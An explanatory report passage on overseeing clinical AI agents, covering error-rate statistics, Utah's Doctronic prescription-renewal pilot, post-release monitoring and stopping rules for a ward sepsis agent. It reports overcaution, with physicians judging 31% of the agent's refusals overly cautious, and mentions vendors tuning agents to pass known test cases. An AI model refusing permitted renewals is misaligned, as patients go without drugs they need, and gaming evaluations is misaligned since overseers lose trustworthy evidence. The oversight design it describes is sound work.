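Suppose reviewers check *n* of the agent's orders and find no serious errors. If each order independently has a probability *p* of containing a serious error, the chance of finding none is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the error rate is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%, which is very close to 3/*n*. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three.

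| Orders reviewed, all free of serious error | Upper bound on the error rate | Serious errors this allows per 400 orders |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 12 |
| 250 | 1.2% | 5 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 1 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.4 |

At 400 lactate orders a month, the ward agent would reach 250 orders in less than three weeks and 3,000 in seven and a half months. A single serious error in *n* orders raises the upper bound on the serious error rate to about 4.7/*n*, so the hospital would then need about 4,700 orders to show a rate below 0.1%.

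The rule assumes that reviewers notice every serious error. If they catch only 60%, the bound becomes 5/*n*, and 3,000 orders with no detected serious errors are consistent with a serious error rate as high as 0.17%. The orders must also be reasonably independent, because the hospital learns much less from twenty orders for the same patient than from twenty orders for different patients.

Error rates are hardest to bound for small groups of patients. If 5% of orders are for dialysis patients, 3,000 error-free orders include only 150 for them, which puts the upper bound on their error rate at 2%. Lowering that bound to 0.1% would take more than 12 years. A hospital is unlikely to wait that long, so it should either exclude dialysis patients from the agent's authority to place orders or openly accept a weaker standard and explain why.

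Testing the agent on old records is faster than testing it on live cases. Replaying a year of records might cover several thousand cases in a week. The replay software must hide corrections and notes added after the moment being replayed, or the agent will look better than it is.

### Utah's prescription pilot

Doctronic's pilot in Utah is the best-documented attempt to release a clinical agent in this way. Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can waive particular rules for a company that wants to test a product. Its contract with Doctronic, signed in October 2025 and published as *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), allows the agent to renew existing prescriptions for 30, 60 or 90 days. The agent may not start a drug, change a treatment or handle controlled substances.

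The patient proves her identity and photographs the pill bottle or label. The agent checks the prescription against Surescripts, a prescription database, then asks about side effects, allergies, other drugs and recent illness. It refers complex or conflicting cases to a physician, and patients and pharmacists can also ask for a physician.

The contract sets out three phases of physician review. For the first 250 patients, physicians review every decision before the renewal goes out. For the next 1,000, they review every decision after the renewal goes out. They then review 5% to 10% of renewals each month. Fierce Healthcare describes the second phase as 10% sampling, but the contract requires a review of every decision.

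#### What the review numbers can show

If the first 250 reviews found no serious errors, the true rate could still be as high as 1.2%, or 12 in every 1,000 renewals. If the second phase also found none, that upper limit would fall to 0.24% across all 1,250 cases. In the third phase, if the agent handled 1,000 renewals a month, physicians would check 50 to 100 of them. A month without a serious error would rule out only rates above 6% with 50 checks, or 3% with 100, although a year without one would rule out much lower rates.

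The state has since tightened the first threshold. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the pilot originally advanced after 250 prescriptions in total, but each medication group must now reach 250 of its own, and the office must still approve the move. This is an improvement because the drug list includes blood thinners as well as allergy tablets. Under the old rule, the 250 might have included only five prescriptions for blood thinners, and five prescriptions without an error can't rule out an error rate of 45%.

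The contract lists agreement with physicians as a benchmark for the first phase but, unlike Utah's later pilots, sets no minimum rate. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy requires Legion Health, which renews psychiatric prescriptions, to reach more than 98% agreement on the first 250 requests and more than 99% on the next 1,000. Doctronic's 91% agreement in the first five months would have fallen short of those thresholds, assuming the two companies measure agreement in the same way.

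Nolla Health, whose app prescribes acne creams, must achieve at least 95% agreement and miss no "hard stops", meaning patients the app should refer to a physician, according to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026). The second condition is sensible but provides limited assurance. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026) reports that physicians review prescriptions in advance for the first 100 patients. If only ten of those patients should trigger a hard stop, the app could catch all ten and still miss a quarter of such patients in later use.

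#### Results and criticism

When a Doctronic physician did not approve a renewal that the agent had recommended, a second physician reviewed it. Fierce Healthcare reports that the first or second physician found the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases. Because the second physician saw only renewals that the first had not approved, the second review could raise the agreement rate but not lower it.

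Physicians also judged 31% of the agent's refusals to be overly cautious. *Healthcare AI*, a slide deck the State of Utah prepared for its medical board, describes overcaution as good, while Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more. Tuning may help patients who need their drugs, but it also changes the agent. Cases physicians reviewed before the change are weaker evidence of how it performs, so the count towards 250 should arguably start again.

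About three months in, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents. Disagreements between the agent and its physicians carried anywhere from no risk to minor-to-moderate risk. Outside testers had found possible vulnerabilities to deliberate misuse. The office had no robust evidence of benefit because it had scheduled most measurements of benefit for later phases. The lack of serious incidents is reassuring about the agent under physician review, but it can't show what would have happened without the physicians.

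The evidence behind the original proposal also came from a different task. Doctronic cited its own study of 500 urgent-care visits, in which its treatment plan aligned with the clinician's in 99.2% of cases. Deciding how to treat a sore throat is quite different from judging whether a patient should stay on a heart drug.

Physicians objected to the process as well as the risk. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained in April that it had learned of the agreement only after it was made, and 11 of its 14 members asked for an immediate suspension. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) rejected the request on the grounds that a physician was still reviewing every renewal. That is a good answer for the first phase, but it doesn't address the board's main concern, that the agent would later authorise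 renewals without enough oversight. The American College of Physicians (2026) wrote to the board in June, urging it to press for physician oversight.

Another dispute is whether the pilot should depend on access to the patient's existing health record, which the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) examined in May. A patient may not remember her last kidney test, and a pill bottle won't show it. A similar fault led to the wrong fluid order, where the agent assumed the patient didn't have a condition because it was missing from the diagnosis list.

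The state has since begun independent checks of the company's data, set up a working group with the board and removed two drugs, butalbital (a sedative in some headache pills) and flecainide (for abnormal heart rhythms). Nolla met the board before its launch, and a physician chosen by the board will oversee reviews of its prescriptions. Federal pressure seems unlikely to add much, since the FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene, according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

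Doctronic was still in the first phase seven months after the January launch. Its first 12-month term was due to end in October 2026, and the office says that any continuation requires a new decision. Slow progress is acceptable in a pilot of this kind, because a staged release is only a useful test if it can hold agents back. The state has said that a missed benchmark stops the advance.

### Monitoring after release

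Once the ward agent places orders itself, the share that nurses cancel is the easiest figure to collect, but it is also easy to misread. If nurses cancel 8% of the agent's orders in January and 3% in June, the agent may have improved. Nurses may also have stopped reading its notices, or learned that cancelling leads to awkward questions.

An independent review of the orders can show whether the agent has improved or the nurses are catching fewer of its mistakes. If 8% of orders were unnecessary in both months, the agent has not improved and the nurses are catching less. The review needs a large sample, since 40 orders from each month are too few to reliably distinguish 8% from 3%. Repeating the planted-error tests also shows whether staff still notice mistakes.

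Utah's contracts require companies to treat a referral to a person as the tool working correctly, and the office says it writes them so that a company gains nothing by referring fewer cases. A hospital that paid its vendor for each order completed without help would give the vendor a reason to refer fewer cases.

Staff will report only some of the incidents they see, and fewer if they expect blame. A month without reports might mean nothing happened or nobody had time to file one. The hospital should compare the reports with events it can find without them, such as cancelled blood draws, repeat tests within an hour, and sepsis cases for which the agent raised no alert.

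The monthly report should break the results down by patient group, including dialysis patients, older people and patients who don't speak the staff's language. Most groups will have too few cases in one month to judge, so the committee should also look at running totals. Three wrong orders out of 20 in one group would justify reviewing the charts, even though chance could explain them.

#### After an update

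The hospital should keep a few thousand past cases and test every new model, prompt or alarm threshold on them before it goes live. If the new version reaches a different decision from the old one in 30 of 3,000 cases, reviewers can read those 30 charts closely. The new version should then run silently beside the old one for a couple of weeks, because stored cases won't reveal a problem with this month's data.

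The hospital should regularly add recent cases to the test set and withhold some cases from the vendor, because a vendor that has seen them all can tune its agent to pass.

### Stopping rules and working without the agent

Some events justify stopping autonomous operation without waiting for statistical evidence. In Utah's pilots for diagnosis and treatment, such as Nolla's, a severe adverse event or critical system failure must be reported to regulators within 24 hours. Autonomous operation also pauses, and the system returns to physician review of every case. Going back one stage is usually better than switching an agent off, because an agent with less authority can still help. A sepsis agent, for example, can draft orders without placing them.

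For slower problems, the hospital needs to agree on a threshold in advance. If it tolerates 5% of lactate orders being unnecessary, a random monthly sample of 40 orders would contain six or more unnecessary ones by chance in only 1.4% of months, so six is a reasonable trigger. But if the true rate tripled to 15%, the sample would reach six in only 57% of months, so a ward that wants to notice sooner has to review more orders.

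Stopping the agent is safe only if the ward can manage without it. Staff may not notice that it has stopped, because a broken agent looks the same as one with nothing to report. Each ward screen should show when the agent last read a patient's data, and the nurse in charge should get a call if that was more than 30 minutes ago. As a fallback, nurses might routinely check for sepsis every four hours, with printed instructions and a doctor they can call. If the agent goes back to drafting orders, the rota needs to allow time for someone to read them, which at 400 orders a month means about 13 drafts a day.

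Staff lose skills they don't use, and some new nurses will never have worked without the agent. New nurses should learn to recognise sepsis before they start receiving the agent's alerts. Each ward could also run one planned shift a month with the agent off and extra staff present. If nurses take far longer to order a lactate test on those shifts, the ward has become dependent on the agent, and the hospital should run these shifts more often before it widens the agent's scope.

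### Sample criteria for the lactate order

In these criteria, a serious error is an order for the wrong patient, an order for somebody the scope excludes, or an order that delays urgent treatment. The numbers are starting points for a hospital to adjust. The agent may move from drafting lactate orders to placing them when all of these are true:

- Its regulatory authorisation covers placing orders, and the vendor must give notice of every update.
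- Reviewers from outside the project have checked 1,000 consecutive orders drafted by the current version and found no serious error. This puts the upper bound at 0.3%.
- No more than 5% of those orders were unnecessary.
- In at least 300 simulated attempts, the software blocked every order for an excluded patient and every order above the cap.
- Nurses opened the agent's messages within ten minutes at least 90% of the time, on night shifts as well as day shifts.
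- Each ward has completed a shift without the agent in the past three months.
- The committee agrees, and a named executive signs a permission that expires after six months.

The hospital takes the permission away under these conditions:

| Event | Response | Who acts |
|---|---|---|
| A serious error | The agent returns to drafts on every ward at once | Any nurse in charge or doctor |
| More than twice the usual number of orders in an hour | Ordering stops until a person has checked why | The software, automatically |
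| Missing patient data or gaps in the log | Ordering stops, and the ward starts its fallback checks | The software, then the nurse in charge |
| Six or more unnecessary orders in a monthly sample of 40 | The agent returns to drafts | The committee |
| Clearly worse results for one patient group | The agent returns to drafts for that group | The committee |
| An update that the hospital has not tested | The agent returns to drafts until the replay and silent run are complete | The clinical safety lead |

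The person who stopped the agent shouldn't have to prove that she was right. Before restoring the permission, the committee needs a written explanation of what went wrong and evidence that the fix works. If the fix changed the software, the count toward 1,000 clean orders restarts from zero.
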